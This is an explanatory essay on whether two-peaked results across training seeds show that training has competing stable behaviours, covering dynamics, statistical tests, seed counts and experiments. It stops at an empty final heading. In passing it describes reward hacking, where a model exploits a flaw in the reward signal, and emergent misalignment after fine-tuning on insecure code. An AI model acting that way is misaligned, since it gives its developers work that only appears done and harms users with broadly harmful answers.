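# Bimodal training outcomes as evidence of competing behavioural attractors

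## Random seeds, post-training and attractors

Training a language model involves many random choices, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Repeating a training run with only the seed changed produces a somewhat different model. Over many repeats, the results often scatter around a single typical value. Occasionally the results are bimodal, meaning their distribution has two separate peaks. Most runs then end near one of two values, and few end between them.

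A split in outcomes across seeds may mean that training has two stable behaviours to settle into, and that small accidents send a run to one or the other. This explanation comes from dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time under a fixed rule. A split could also come from a crude measurement or from stopping a run halfway. Evidence on what these splits reveal about training is thin because large models are expensive to train. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, gives cost as the reason comparisons over several seeds are rare, and itself uses only three, which is too few to show two peaks.

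### Shaping a model after pretraining

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. If you ask a base model for the capital of Italy, it may well continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions come in lists in its training text. This example is from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, the further training that shapes a pretrained model's behaviour. Post-training has two main forms.

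In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and good responses to them, then adjust the model's weights (its numerical parameters) so that each of those responses becomes more probable. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. In the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how post-training improves reasoning, supervised fine-tuning maximises

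Σ log π(y|x),

where the sum runs over the collected pairs. Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no model responses to copy. The model samples its own responses, a reward function R scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

Σ E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π(·|x).

In the supervised fine-tuning formula, y comes from a fixed file, whereas in the reinforcement learning formula the model generates y, so each version of the model produces the training data for the next. An answer that happens to score well early on becomes more frequent and then supplies more of the later training signal. The same loop can entrench reward hacking, where the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward signal instead of doing the intended task.

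Either form can update every weight. Developers can use fewer computing resources by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead, which means freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added matrices.

### What a seed changes

Here, a recipe means everything developers fix in advance about a training run, and the seed determines the rest. The recipe consists of the starting model, the data, their order or the rule for sampling them, the reward, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update).

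All runs of a recipe share one starting model, but the seed sets, among other things, the random initial weights in a low-rank adapter or new output layer. Pretraining has its own seeds, which also affect the model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small models whose pretraining differed only in the seed. The models' predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply as the models began to use context. They then slowly converged again, except in the smallest models. Using the same starting model for every run removes this variation from the comparison.

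The seed also sets the order of the training examples. Researchers fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model, got quite different results with different seeds and traced this to both the initial weights and the data order. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) separates the two by training models on three shuffles of the data and five sets of initial weights. Both had about equal influence on accuracy for inputs unlike the training data, but neither affected accuracy for inputs similar to it.

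Reinforcement learning also introduces randomness through the sampled answers. A modest run may take 300 steps and sample eight answers to each of four prompts at every step, for a total of 9,600 random draws. Each batch influences what the model will produce in the next.

Finally, two runs with the same seed can differ because of rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the grouping depends on the hardware and on how the software divides the work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that when two candidate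 tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. The two runs then produce different text, and in reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own output, they also get different training data.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on an arithmetic puzzle, using 20 seeds. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle, but they also measured how often the model admitted failure when it had failed. Across seeds, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, while the rate of admission ranged from 26% to 90%. They then kept the seed fixed and changed only how the software divided each batch, which leaves the update identical in exact arithmetic but changes the rounding. Across six such configurations, the rate of admission ranged from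 19% to 85%, about as widely as it had across seeds. Five repeats of one configuration matched bit for bit, which indicates that the variation between configurations came from rounding.

Engineers can remove the numerical part of the variation between runs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. This makes a run repeatable, but a trivial change might still have produced a different result.

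Readers of published results should also check what the "seed" controlled. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, the seed set the initial weights but did not affect how the data was shuffled, so all three runs in each group saw the same examples in the same order. The paper discloses this and treats the spread it measured between runs as a lower bound.

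### Attractors, basins and the separator

Suppose a single number x describes the state of some system, and that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³.

The system rests where the right-hand side is zero, at x = −1, 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1, x is larger than x³, so the rate is positive and x climbs towards 1. Above 1, x³ is larger, so the rate is negative and x falls back towards 1. The negative side mirrors this, with −1 in place of 1. Small displacements from 1 or −1 therefore die out, while small displacements from 0 grow. Physicists call the system a double well because its motion can be pictured as a ball rolling on a landscape of height x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has two valleys with a hilltop between them.

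The points −1 and 1 are attractors, which are states the system returns to after a small disturbance. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. The basin of 1 is every positive number, and the basin of −1 is every negative number. The boundary at 0 is the separator, or separatrix, and near it a tiny difference in the starting state determines which attractor the system reaches.

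If the starting points are random and follow a bell curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, the separator at zero is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. About 66% of runs then start above zero and end at 1, and the other 34% end at −1. The end points have two peaks with nothing between them, although the starting points had a single peak close to the separator, so a bimodal result does not require a bimodal cause.

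The separation takes time. At time 1, about 30% of these runs still lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and a histogram would show a broad spread. At time 3, only 4% remain in that range. The runs that stay there longest started closest to the separator, where the rate of change is nearly zero.

Adding a constant push c tilts the landscape, so that dx/dt = x − x³ + c. With c = 0.2, the attractors move only a little, to about −0.88 and 1.09, but the separator moves to −0.21, and the same bell curve of starting points now sends 79% of runs to the upper attractor. As c grows, the lower attractor and the separator approach each other. They meet when c reaches √(4/27), about 0.385, and vanish above it, because that is the largest downward rate that x − x³ can reach between −1 and 0. With c = 0.4, every run ends near 1.16, wherever it began. A push below −0.385 removes the upper attractor in the same way.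 *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) uses this equation for parts of the climate such as the Greenland ice sheet, with −1 as the pre-industrial state, 1 as the collapsed state and c as a stand-in for warming.

In training, a change of recipe would play the part of c. Making the reward favour one behaviour slightly more might shift the proportions of a split for a while and then, past some threshold, end it. A behavioural attractor is by analogy a behaviour to which further training returns a model after a small disturbance, and its basin of attraction is the set of training states from which a run ends there. (A loss basin, which comes up later, is something else: a region of weight space where one can move in a straight line from model to model without a rise in loss, the error that training reduces.)

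The analogy is loose in two places. First, a training state consists of millions or billions of weights, and any measured behaviour summarises it in one number, so two runs with equal scores may be in quite different states. Second, training receives fresh randomness at every step, not only at the start as in the double well above, so a run can cross a separator late. Feng and colleagues tested for late divergence by saving the complete state of a run at step 150 of 300 and continuing it ten times with different sampled answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten continuations ended with rates of admission between 11% and 88%. The other seven tests gave narrower spreads.

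Feng and colleagues report a wide range but do not claim two clusters, so those numbers should not be read as evidence of two attractors. They attribute the range to training that only weakly constrains the behaviour, and a side experiment supports this explanation. When the fine-tuning examples contained the phrase "Thanks for the question" but nothing in the prompt determined when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning varied from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The results without a marker best fit a nearly flat landscape, in which a run can end at almost any frequency.

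### Variation within a model and between runs

Suppose a developer trains ten models from one recipe, reads 100 answers from each, and finds that 400 of the 1,000 answers are bad. Every model could be misbehaving in about 40% of its answers, in which case the ten scores would lie close to 40, with a sampling error of about five points. Or four models could be misbehaving always and the other six never, which would give the same pooled average but individual scores of 100 and 0. Only this second case, a split between runs, bears on whether training has two behaviours to settle into. In the first case, a model that misbehaves in 40% of its answers may be the single stable result of the recipe.

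Real cases mix variation between seeds with variation between a single model's answers. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, in the best-known case computer code with security holes. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a 2025 post by two of the researchers who described the effect, lists both among its sources of variance. Even their strongest case, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight questions that they had picked. That average doesn't show how much the fine-tuned copies differ from one another. The post recommends training at least a couple of models for every setup. A couple is enough to notice that seeds matter, but far too few to show the shape of the distribution of results over many runs.

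Researchers who study language model conversations also use the word "attractor". Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and found that two copies of one model drift towards a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, Anthropic's name for a pattern in conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping report that more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to symbols with almost no words. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so drift to a fixed theme is no evidence about the attractors of training.

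Ecologists have debated for decades whether a distribution with two peaks is evidence of two stable states. Satellite data show that tropical land with intermediate rainfall tends to have either dense or sparse tree cover, with little in between. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) reviews the dispute. The most widely accepted explanation is that both states sustain themselves, because regular fires keep savanna open while closed forest shades out the grass that would carry fire. Critics reply that the places may differ in their local conditions. Paige and colleagues add that the inference also requires each patch to have had time to approach its attractor, and that a slow transition can look like a stable state. The cleanest test would hold all conditions constant and vary only the starting point, which is rarely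 feasible with a forest but is possible, though expensive, with a training recipe. Repeated runs of the same recipe largely answer the critics' objection because the runs share nearly all their conditions. They don't resolve the problem of time, since a histogram of final scores shows where the runs stopped but not whether they would have stayed there.

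## What two clusters of results do and do not show

If a histogram of only a dozen runs has two humps, the gap between them may be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, something other than two attractors may have produced it. With enough seeds, a statistical test can show whether the gap is due to chance, but finding its cause takes further experiments on the trained models.

### Establishing that there are two modes

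In the earlier example of ten models, four always misbehave and six never do. The mean and standard error would be 40% ± 16 points, and adding seeds would only narrow the error bar around a value that no run takes. The mean can also hide a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), average accuracy over seeds rises fairly smoothly with model size, while the most common accuracy jumps.

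A reader who has only the mean and the standard deviation between runs can check for a split. If a score lies between 0 and 1 and its distribution has a single peak, its standard deviation cannot exceed 1/3. The four-and-six split has a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is too high for a single peak, although the estimate of the standard deviation is rough with few runs.

With the individual scores in hand, the usual tool is Hartigan's dip test, published in 1985. Plot, for each value x, the share of runs that scored x or less. The result is a staircase, F(x), climbing from 0 to 1. If the underlying distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance from the staircase to the nearest curve G of that shape, where distance means the largest vertical gap:

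Dip = min over G of ( max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| ).

To judge an observed dip, one draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and checks how often their dips are at least as large, as Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) explain in *Z-Dip*. The uniform distribution is the reference because it is the single-peaked case hardest to tell from two peaks.

If half the runs score exactly 0 and half exactly 1, the cumulative share of runs jumps to 0.5 at a score of 0, stays flat, and jumps to 1 at a score of 1. The cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution can match one of these jumps, at its peak, but the closest such curve passes through the middle of the other, so the dip is 0.25, the largest value possible. If the smaller group holds a share p of the runs, the dip is p/2. The dip of a uniform sample of n runs exceeds about 0.5/√n only 5% of the time. For 20 runs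 that threshold is about 0.11, so the test will usually miss a minority of fewer than about five runs, however far their scores are from the rest. For 100 runs the limit is about ten.

The two humps must also be well separated for the dip test to detect them. In a simulation in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, two equal bell curves had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before the test became significant, even with 31,000 points. Di Martino and colleagues worry that the test flags trivial irregularities in very large samples, but nobody will train enough language models for that to matter. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which studies animal ornaments using small data sets, calls the test excessively conservative at such sizes. To correct for this, it draws the comparison samples from a single-peaked curve fitted to the data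 instead of from a uniform distribution.

The main alternative is to fit two models to the scores, one a single normal distribution and the other a weighted sum of two, and to compare how well they fit. The sum always fits at least as well because it has more parameters: two means, two standard deviations and a weight, against one mean and one standard deviation. The Bayesian information criterion charges for them:

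BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n,

where L is the highest likelihood the model reaches, k its number of parameters and n the number of runs. Lower is better. *Generating Time-Based Label Refinements to Discover More Precise Process Models* (2017), which uses such mixtures on event logs, adds a component only if the BIC falls by more than 10. Take 20 runs, ten around 0.2 and ten around 0.8, each group with a standard deviation of 0.05. Going from one normal to two improves ln L by about 22 and costs 3 × ln 20, or 9, so the BIC falls by about 35. If only two of the 20 runs are in the lower group, it still falls by about 31, while the dip, at 0.05, is nowhere near its threshold.

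A sum of two normals also fits better than a single normal when the data form one lopsided or long-tailed hump, and two components need not make two peaks. *Mixture Models in Astronomy* (2017) states that an equal mix has two peaks only if the means lie more than two standard deviations apart. The fit itself can fail when runs tie exactly, say at a rate of zero, because a component can shrink onto them and drive the likelihood to infinity. The textbook significance test for comparing likelihoods does not apply either. If there is really one component, the second component's weight is zero, which is at the edge of its permitted range, and the theory behind the test does not hold there. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes McLachlan's alternative, which is to simulate many data sets from the fitted single normal, fit both models to each, and see how often the improvement in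 fit is at least as large as in the real data.

Some papers report a bimodality coefficient, the squared skewness plus one, divided by the kurtosis, and treat any value above 0.555 as a sign of two peaks. The coefficient is a poor guide for training runs. In its large-sample form it equals 1, its maximum, whenever the runs take exactly two values, so nine runs at zero and one at 100% score the same as an even split. *Good things peak in pairs*, a note on the coefficient, adds that it allows no proper significance test and advises using it together with the dip test. For a few dozen runs, a plot of every score, shown with the dip test and the mixture comparison, is more informative than any one of these numbers.

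### How many seeds it takes

No test can detect a cluster that the sample missed. If a share p of all possible runs ends in the rarer outcome, n independent seeds all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A single run with that outcome doesn't establish a cluster either, since it may be an accident and a cluster needs at least two runs.

| Share of runs in the rarer outcome | Chance that five seeds miss it | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it twice |
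|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 473 |

Feng and colleagues used 20 seeds, a large number for post-training, but an outcome with a one-in-ten chance per run would still not appear in any of the 20 runs 12% of the time. Three seeds are far too few to reveal two clusters reliably. If the outcomes split 80–20, all three runs land in the same cluster 52% of the time, and a paper based on those runs would then report a small error bar.

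In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning under safety constraints, with 20 seeds for each of eight methods on eight tasks. They measured how the 95% confidence interval of the final score narrowed as they added seeds. Its half-width averaged about 90% of the mean at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. On two of the tasks, though, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not. This could not have been detected from the three-seed interval alone. These were small control networks, but the same small-sample arithmetic applies to language models.

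Comparing two recipes takes more runs again. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives the standard formula for the number of seeds per recipe:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² · 2σ² / Δ².

Δ is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The two z values are 1.96, for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If σ is five percentage points, as in Verma's runs, detecting a five-point difference takes 16 seeds per recipe, a three-point difference takes 44, and a two-point difference takes 99. Verma says results of this kind usually rest on one or three seeds.

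The σ in the formula has to come from repeated runs. Using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test set, gives a meaningless answer. σ also varies widely between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances in accuracy over five seeds of 18.22 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.07 on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same. By the formula, detecting a two-point difference would take 72 seeds per recipe on RTE and less than one on QQP.

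Detecting an improvement takes the most runs when the split is real, because each run then lands in one cluster or the other at random and σ approaches its maximum. A developer needs about 80 runs with each training recipe to show that a change has cut the share of bad runs from 40% to 20%.

### Four duller causes of a split

Suppose the seeds are there and the two humps are beyond doubt. Several mechanisms can produce them with no second attractor.

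A measured rate that rises steeply with a hidden score can form two clusters even when the scores form only one. Suppose each run ends with a hidden score h, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measured rate of the behaviour is the logistic function of 10h, 1/(1 + e^(−10h)). The rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9 whenever h is more than 0.22 from zero, which happens in 83% of runs, so the histogram of rates has a tall peak at each end. Replacing the 10 with any multiplier above √2 (about 1.41) also gives two peaks.

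Such curves arise easily in language models. When a model chooses between two tokens, the probability of one is a logistic function of the difference between their internal scores. If the evaluation always takes the more probable token instead of sampling, the curve becomes a step, and a shift from 49% to 51% changes the answer every time. *In search of noise-induced bimodality* (Kim and Sauro, 2012) discusses the same effect in cells. The activity of a signalling protein had two peaks across a cell population, although the evidence was against the positive feedback that would make a two-way switch. The incoming signal varied from cell to cell around one typical value, and the protein responded only above a threshold. In the paper's simulations, widening the spread of the input was enough to produce two peaks in the output.

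Scoring the same models on a continuous metric, such as the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), computed from token probabilities, helps check whether a steep readout produced the two clusters. In the example, this recovers the single bell curve. But Kim and Sauro also warn that a logarithmic scale can create a second peak that is absent on the ordinary scale. Because the number of peaks depends on the scale, finding two on one scale and one on another is weak evidence either way. An empty gap between the clusters is stronger evidence, because no smooth stretching of the scale can fill it. In the example, the steep readout leaves 17% of runs in the middle range, or about five in 30, so it is a poor explanation for results with no runs there.

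Two clusters can appear because training stopped partway through a transition that every run eventually makes. Suppose each run switches from never showing a behaviour to always showing it within a few steps, and the onset is spread evenly between steps 100 and 200. A histogram at step 150 shows two equal groups, but at step 300 there is only one. The proportions depend on when the developer stops training, with 20% of runs switched at step 120 and 80% at step 180. This distinguishes a late transition from two attractors, where the proportions settle and the gap between the groups becomes clearer as training continues.

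So the remedy is to train longer, but how much longer is hard to say. If each unswitched run has a 0.2% chance of switching at every step, 55% are still unswitched after 300 steps and the two groups look settled, but only 2% remain unswitched after 2,000. Where onset times have been measured, they can help to decide how long to train. An attractor that has recently vanished causes a different kind of delay. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes ranges of conditions in which a system has no steady state left and still moves very slowly. In the tilted double well at c = 0.4, the lower attractor no longer exists, yet a run that starts at −1 needs about 17 units of time to climb to 0, because it slows down where the attractor used to be. Without the tilt, most runs had separated into the two groups within three units.

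Cut-off answers can split scores into two clusters. Suppose all 20 models trained with one recipe would solve 80% of their puzzles if allowed to finish, but six of them now write such long answers that 70% hit the length limit. A scorer that counts missing answers as wrong will give 14 models 80% and six models 24%. Raising the limit, or counting cut-off answers separately, brings the six back to 80%.

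A run may also stay where it began because it never gets a learning signal. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Verma describes, the update depends on how the answers to one prompt differ in reward, so a prompt whose answers all fail produces no update. If the base model earns the reward once in 10,000 attempts, a run with 9,600 sampled answers has a 38% chance of never producing a success. If one success is enough to start learning, 62% of runs learn and 38% finish where they began. The unchanged runs look stable only because they received no updates. With ten times as many samples, fewer than one run in 10,000 would remain unchanged. Tomilin and colleagues saw a related problem in their hardest tasks, which still had wide intervals with 20 seeds because the robot occasionally failed to learn anything useful. But a flat training curve doesn't prove that a run has failed. Verma reports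 a mathematics run that logged zero loss on 70% of its steps while it learned steadily on the rest, so developers have to look at the rewards and read the outputs.

**Noise and inconsistency in the evaluation.** For a model with a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points on 36 questions and 4.4 points on 500. This noise blurs a histogram. On its own it produces one broad hump, but it produces two when the questions are near copies. Twenty rewordings of one question carry little more information than the question itself, and each model will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Using two versions of the test can also create two clusters. Verma scored one checkpoint under two evaluations of 500 samples and got 30.8% and 23.1%, a conflict the book leaves unresolved. If half the seeds of a very consistent recipe had been scored with each version, they would have formed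 two clusters nearly four standard errors apart.

An unnoticed difference between the runs can also produce two clusters. In *Bistability versus Bimodal Distributions in Gene Regulatory Processes from Population Balance*, Shu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) simulated bacteria that carry a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, whose genes can switch on. They chose parameters under which a single cell has only one stable state. The population still showed two peaks, because cells held different numbers of copies of the plasmid. In training, the equivalent would be runs that used different versions of a library or different copies of a data file. Rescoring every model on fresh, unrelated questions under one fixed procedure exposes the evaluation problems, because models stay in the same groups only if the groups are real. It won't reveal a difference in the training itself, which has to be checked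 in the logs.

### Disturbing a trained model

Rescoring and longer training can rule out more mundane explanations, but testing whether a model returns to its behaviour requires perturbing it. Ecologists reached the same conclusion after long debate. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) hold that field observations can only suggest alternative stable states. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, likewise set aside purely observational studies because their results are open to other explanations. They count four kinds of experiment as conclusive, all of which test predictions that follow from hysteresis, the tendency of a system to return by a different path from the one it left by.

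Paige and colleagues distinguish a pulse, a brief disturbance that leaves the conditions as they were, from a press, which changes a condition and maintains the change.

In a pulse experiment on a language model, researchers could take a finished model from the group that misbehaves, fine-tune it briefly on examples of good behaviour until its rate of misbehaviour drops somewhat, then resume the original recipe and track the rate. In the double well, a state pushed from 1 down to 0.3 is back above 0.9 after 1.9 units of time, but a state pushed to −0.1 has crossed the separator and goes on to −1. A series of increasingly large pushes therefore confirms the attractor and locates its edge. With a single attractor, models from both groups would end up at the same rate. On a flat landscape, a model would stay where the push left it. This is the likely result for the phrase "Thanks for the question"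 in the experiment of Feng and colleagues, because nothing in training held its frequency in place.

A developer can also vary only the starting point, which is rarely feasible with a forest. The developer would prepare copies of the starting model that show the behaviour in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of answers, then run the same training recipe on each. If there are two attractors, copies that start below a threshold will end near one rate and copies that start above it will end near another. If there is one attractor, all five will end at the same rate. If the landscape is flat, they will stay roughly in their original order.

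These experiments can go wrong in two ways. First, many recipes shrink the updates towards zero by the end of training. A model resumed at that point will barely change, whether or not its state is stable, so the experimenter must make the updates large enough to move it and give an undisturbed copy the same extra training for comparison. Second, the result depends on the kind of disturbance. Paige and colleagues stress that a state is stable only with respect to some class of disturbances. A model might recover from random noise in its weights yet change permanently after training on 50 well-chosen examples, and an experimenter who tried only the noise would call it stable.

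### Sweeping a condition up and back

A press experiment changes the training recipe. In the double well, as the push c rises slowly from −0.5 to 0.5, the state follows the lower attractor, creeping up to −0.58 by the time c reaches 0.385, and then jumps to 1.15. As c falls again, the state stays high even after c passes zero, and drops only when c reaches −0.385. Between the two thresholds, the state is low while c rises and high while c falls, a pattern called hysteresis.

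In a training recipe, c might be the size of a small bonus for admitting failure, or the share of harmful examples in the data. An experimenter trains a model until its behaviour settles, raises the bonus slightly, continues training the same model, and repeats, then lowers the bonus by the same steps. Restarting from the base model at each level would defeat the purpose, because it would erase the effects of training at earlier levels. Beisner et al. (2003) point out that ecologists had approached alternative stable states in two ways, through shifts in the state under constant conditions and through changes in the conditions themselves, and that both need the same type of experimental evidence.

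The main risk in interpreting a sweep is that its speed can produce a loop without a second attractor. Suppose a system has a single attractor at c, so that dx/dt = c − x. If c rises at a rate r, the state lags below it by r, and if c falls at the same rate, the state lags above it by r, which produces a loop of height 2r. Repeating the sweep at half the speed halves this loop, while a loop caused by two attractors keeps most of its width. Speed can also mislead in the other direction. Hastings and colleagues describe systems that follow a slow change but tip under a fast one. A flat landscape leaves a loop at any speed, because nothing undoes the effect of earlier pushes. A sweep therefore needs an accompanying pulse experiment to test whether small disturbances die out.

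Ecologists have managed such experiments only occasionally. *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* reports a hysteresis loop in cyanobacteria under light stress, and notes that earlier unambiguous demonstrations had come only from cells and metabolism. In *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs*, Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) tested the old suspicion that overfished reefs stay dominated by seaweed. At the grazing levels present on the reefs, they found hysteresis in the lagoon but not on the outer reef. Two attractors can exist only within a certain range of a condition, so a split found at one learning rate or data mix is evidence about that setting, and neighbouring settings need their own runs.

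Paige and colleagues explain why finding a loop in which a behaviour reinforces itself is not enough to show that there are two attractors. Mathematicians have proved that, in a broad class of models, two stable states require a positive feedback loop. The absence of any loop would therefore rule out two stable states in those models, but a loop can also exist when there is only one. In a standard model of two competing species, for example, each species helps itself by suppressing its rival, which amounts to positive feedback. If each harms its rival twice as much as it harms itself, there can be two stable outcomes. If each harms its rival half as much as it harms itself, the loop is still there, but the species always settle into the same coexistence.

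### One cluster can hide a second attractor

Two attractors also don't guarantee two clusters of results. Shu and colleagues simulated bacteria with parameters that give a single cell two stable states. When they simulated 30,000 cells in isolation, the cells split into two groups. When the cells shared the surrounding fluid, which carried a molecule that holds the cells' switch off, the population had a single peak. Even a population that began with two peaks merged into one. Training runs don't share a fluid, so this mechanism has no obvious counterpart there.

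A recipe may have a second attractor that none of its runs reach, because all runs start from the same base model and the seed may scatter them too little to reach another basin. In the untilted double well, 34% of runs went to the lower attractor when the starting points had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a mean of 0.5 and half the spread, only 2.3% go there, so half of all studies with 30 seeds would include no such run. With a mean of 1 and the same narrow spread, about three runs in 100,000 would go there, too few to detect with any practical number of seeds, although the second attractor is as stable as before. Developers can still find it by deliberately starting runs in different places, as in the experiment with five prepared copies. The same recipe may also reach it without this intervention from next year's base model, if that model happens to start closer to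 the separator.

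## Studies that trained the same model many times

Few researchers have trained the same recipe enough times for a dip test to be informative. Most who have done so used small models and artificial tasks, where a run takes a few hours on one graphics processor. Post-training studies usually use only three to six seeds, even when they are about variation between runs.

### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

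The largest study, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the answer backwards. The researchers tested the models on longer inputs than any in training, using length 60 for counting (at most 30 in training) and length 40 for addition (at most 35 in training). At every model size, they trained 250 counting models and 200 addition models that differed only in the random seed.

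At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer inputs and one that mostly failed. With 200 runs, the dip test can detect a minority group of about 14 runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for two large groups.

As the addition models grew, the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, apart from one jump between two layers and three. A curve drawn from one run per size can look quite different. In the counting task, the runs with seed 93 go from failure to success between two neighbouring sizes, while those with seed 205 improve almost linearly. The same seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws. It jumps where a run from the successful group follows one from the failing group. Researchers have long argued over whether abilities that appear suddenly in larger models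 are real or come from crude metrics. On these tasks, the jump in a single curve is real, but the size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

The success rate can also fall as models grow. Widening the counting models first lowered their average accuracy and then raised it. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, so the average initially fell because fewer runs succeeded.

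The group of successful runs appeared abruptly as layers were added. One-layer counting models were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training, but they all failed on long inputs, however wide they were. At three layers, a group of highly successful runs appeared, before success became the usual outcome. Similarly, a second valley appears abruptly in the tilted double well when the push reaches a threshold, and a stronger push then mainly changes the share of outcomes in each valley.

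The scoring could have produced the two groups, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is, which turns small differences in per-digit accuracy into large differences in score. A model that gets each of 40 digits right 99% of the time, independently, solves 67% of the sums. At 95% per digit it solves 13%, and at 90% it solves 1.5%. The researchers rescored the models on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The addition runs still formed two groups, but the failing counting runs formed only a broad bulge on this scale.

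The failing runs, however, may stay where they are because nothing moves them, rather than because training holds them in place. The researchers trained all the models until they had converged on the training data, which left few errors for further training to correct. A pulse experiment could distinguish this from a real attractor, but the researchers did not run one. It would take little compute, since an addition run takes at most six hours on one processor.

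### Resetting part of a pretrained model

The same study contains the best statistical evidence of two modes in a pretrained language model. Because pretraining dozens of large models would have cost too much, the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave random new weights to the last attention layer and the output head, which converts the network's internal state into token probabilities. They then trained all the weights on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mix they tested.

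With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most copies of the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies split into two groups. One stayed near 0% because its models did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. Above 20% MMLU, all 80 copies scored around the guessing rate or higher. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether the models answered in the required format, and much less in what they knew about the subjects.

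The two groups at 10% MMLU also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, a continuous measure, where the dip test gave p < 0.001. The training losses of the same models formed a single smooth peak. Kim and Sauro warn that a logarithmic scale can create a second peak, which is a concern for a loss, but here the accuracies also form two groups. The experiment therefore passes the statistical test, and a steep readout does not explain the result.

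Some copies might have failed because training stopped too early. The smaller model trained for only two epochs (passes through the data), while the updates shrank steadily towards zero, so the failing copies may not have learned the format yet. If so, a larger share of exam questions would help every copy learn it before training ended, which fits what the researchers saw.

Their own explanation is that abilities compete for capacity. A small model cannot hold every ability that its training data calls for, so the initial weights and data order influence which ones it acquires. The larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not split at 10% MMLU, which fits this account. But it also trained for five epochs instead of two, so it had more time to learn the format. Training the smaller model for five epochs would help to separate the two explanations. If the failing group then disappeared,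 its models had only needed more training.

Resetting layers also imitates ordinary post-training poorly, because ordinary runs all start from the same working model. Even a low-rank adapter usually leaves the model's output unchanged at first, since one of its matrices starts at zero. Each reset copy instead starts with its output scrambled in a different way and must relearn a skill that the original model had. In the double-well picture, resets scatter the starting points far more widely than seeds normally would, and some may land in basins that no normal run would enter. The 10% split shows that copies of a pretrained network can end in two groups, but it can't be used to estimate how often fine-tuning a working model would produce such a split.

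### Two rules that fit the same data

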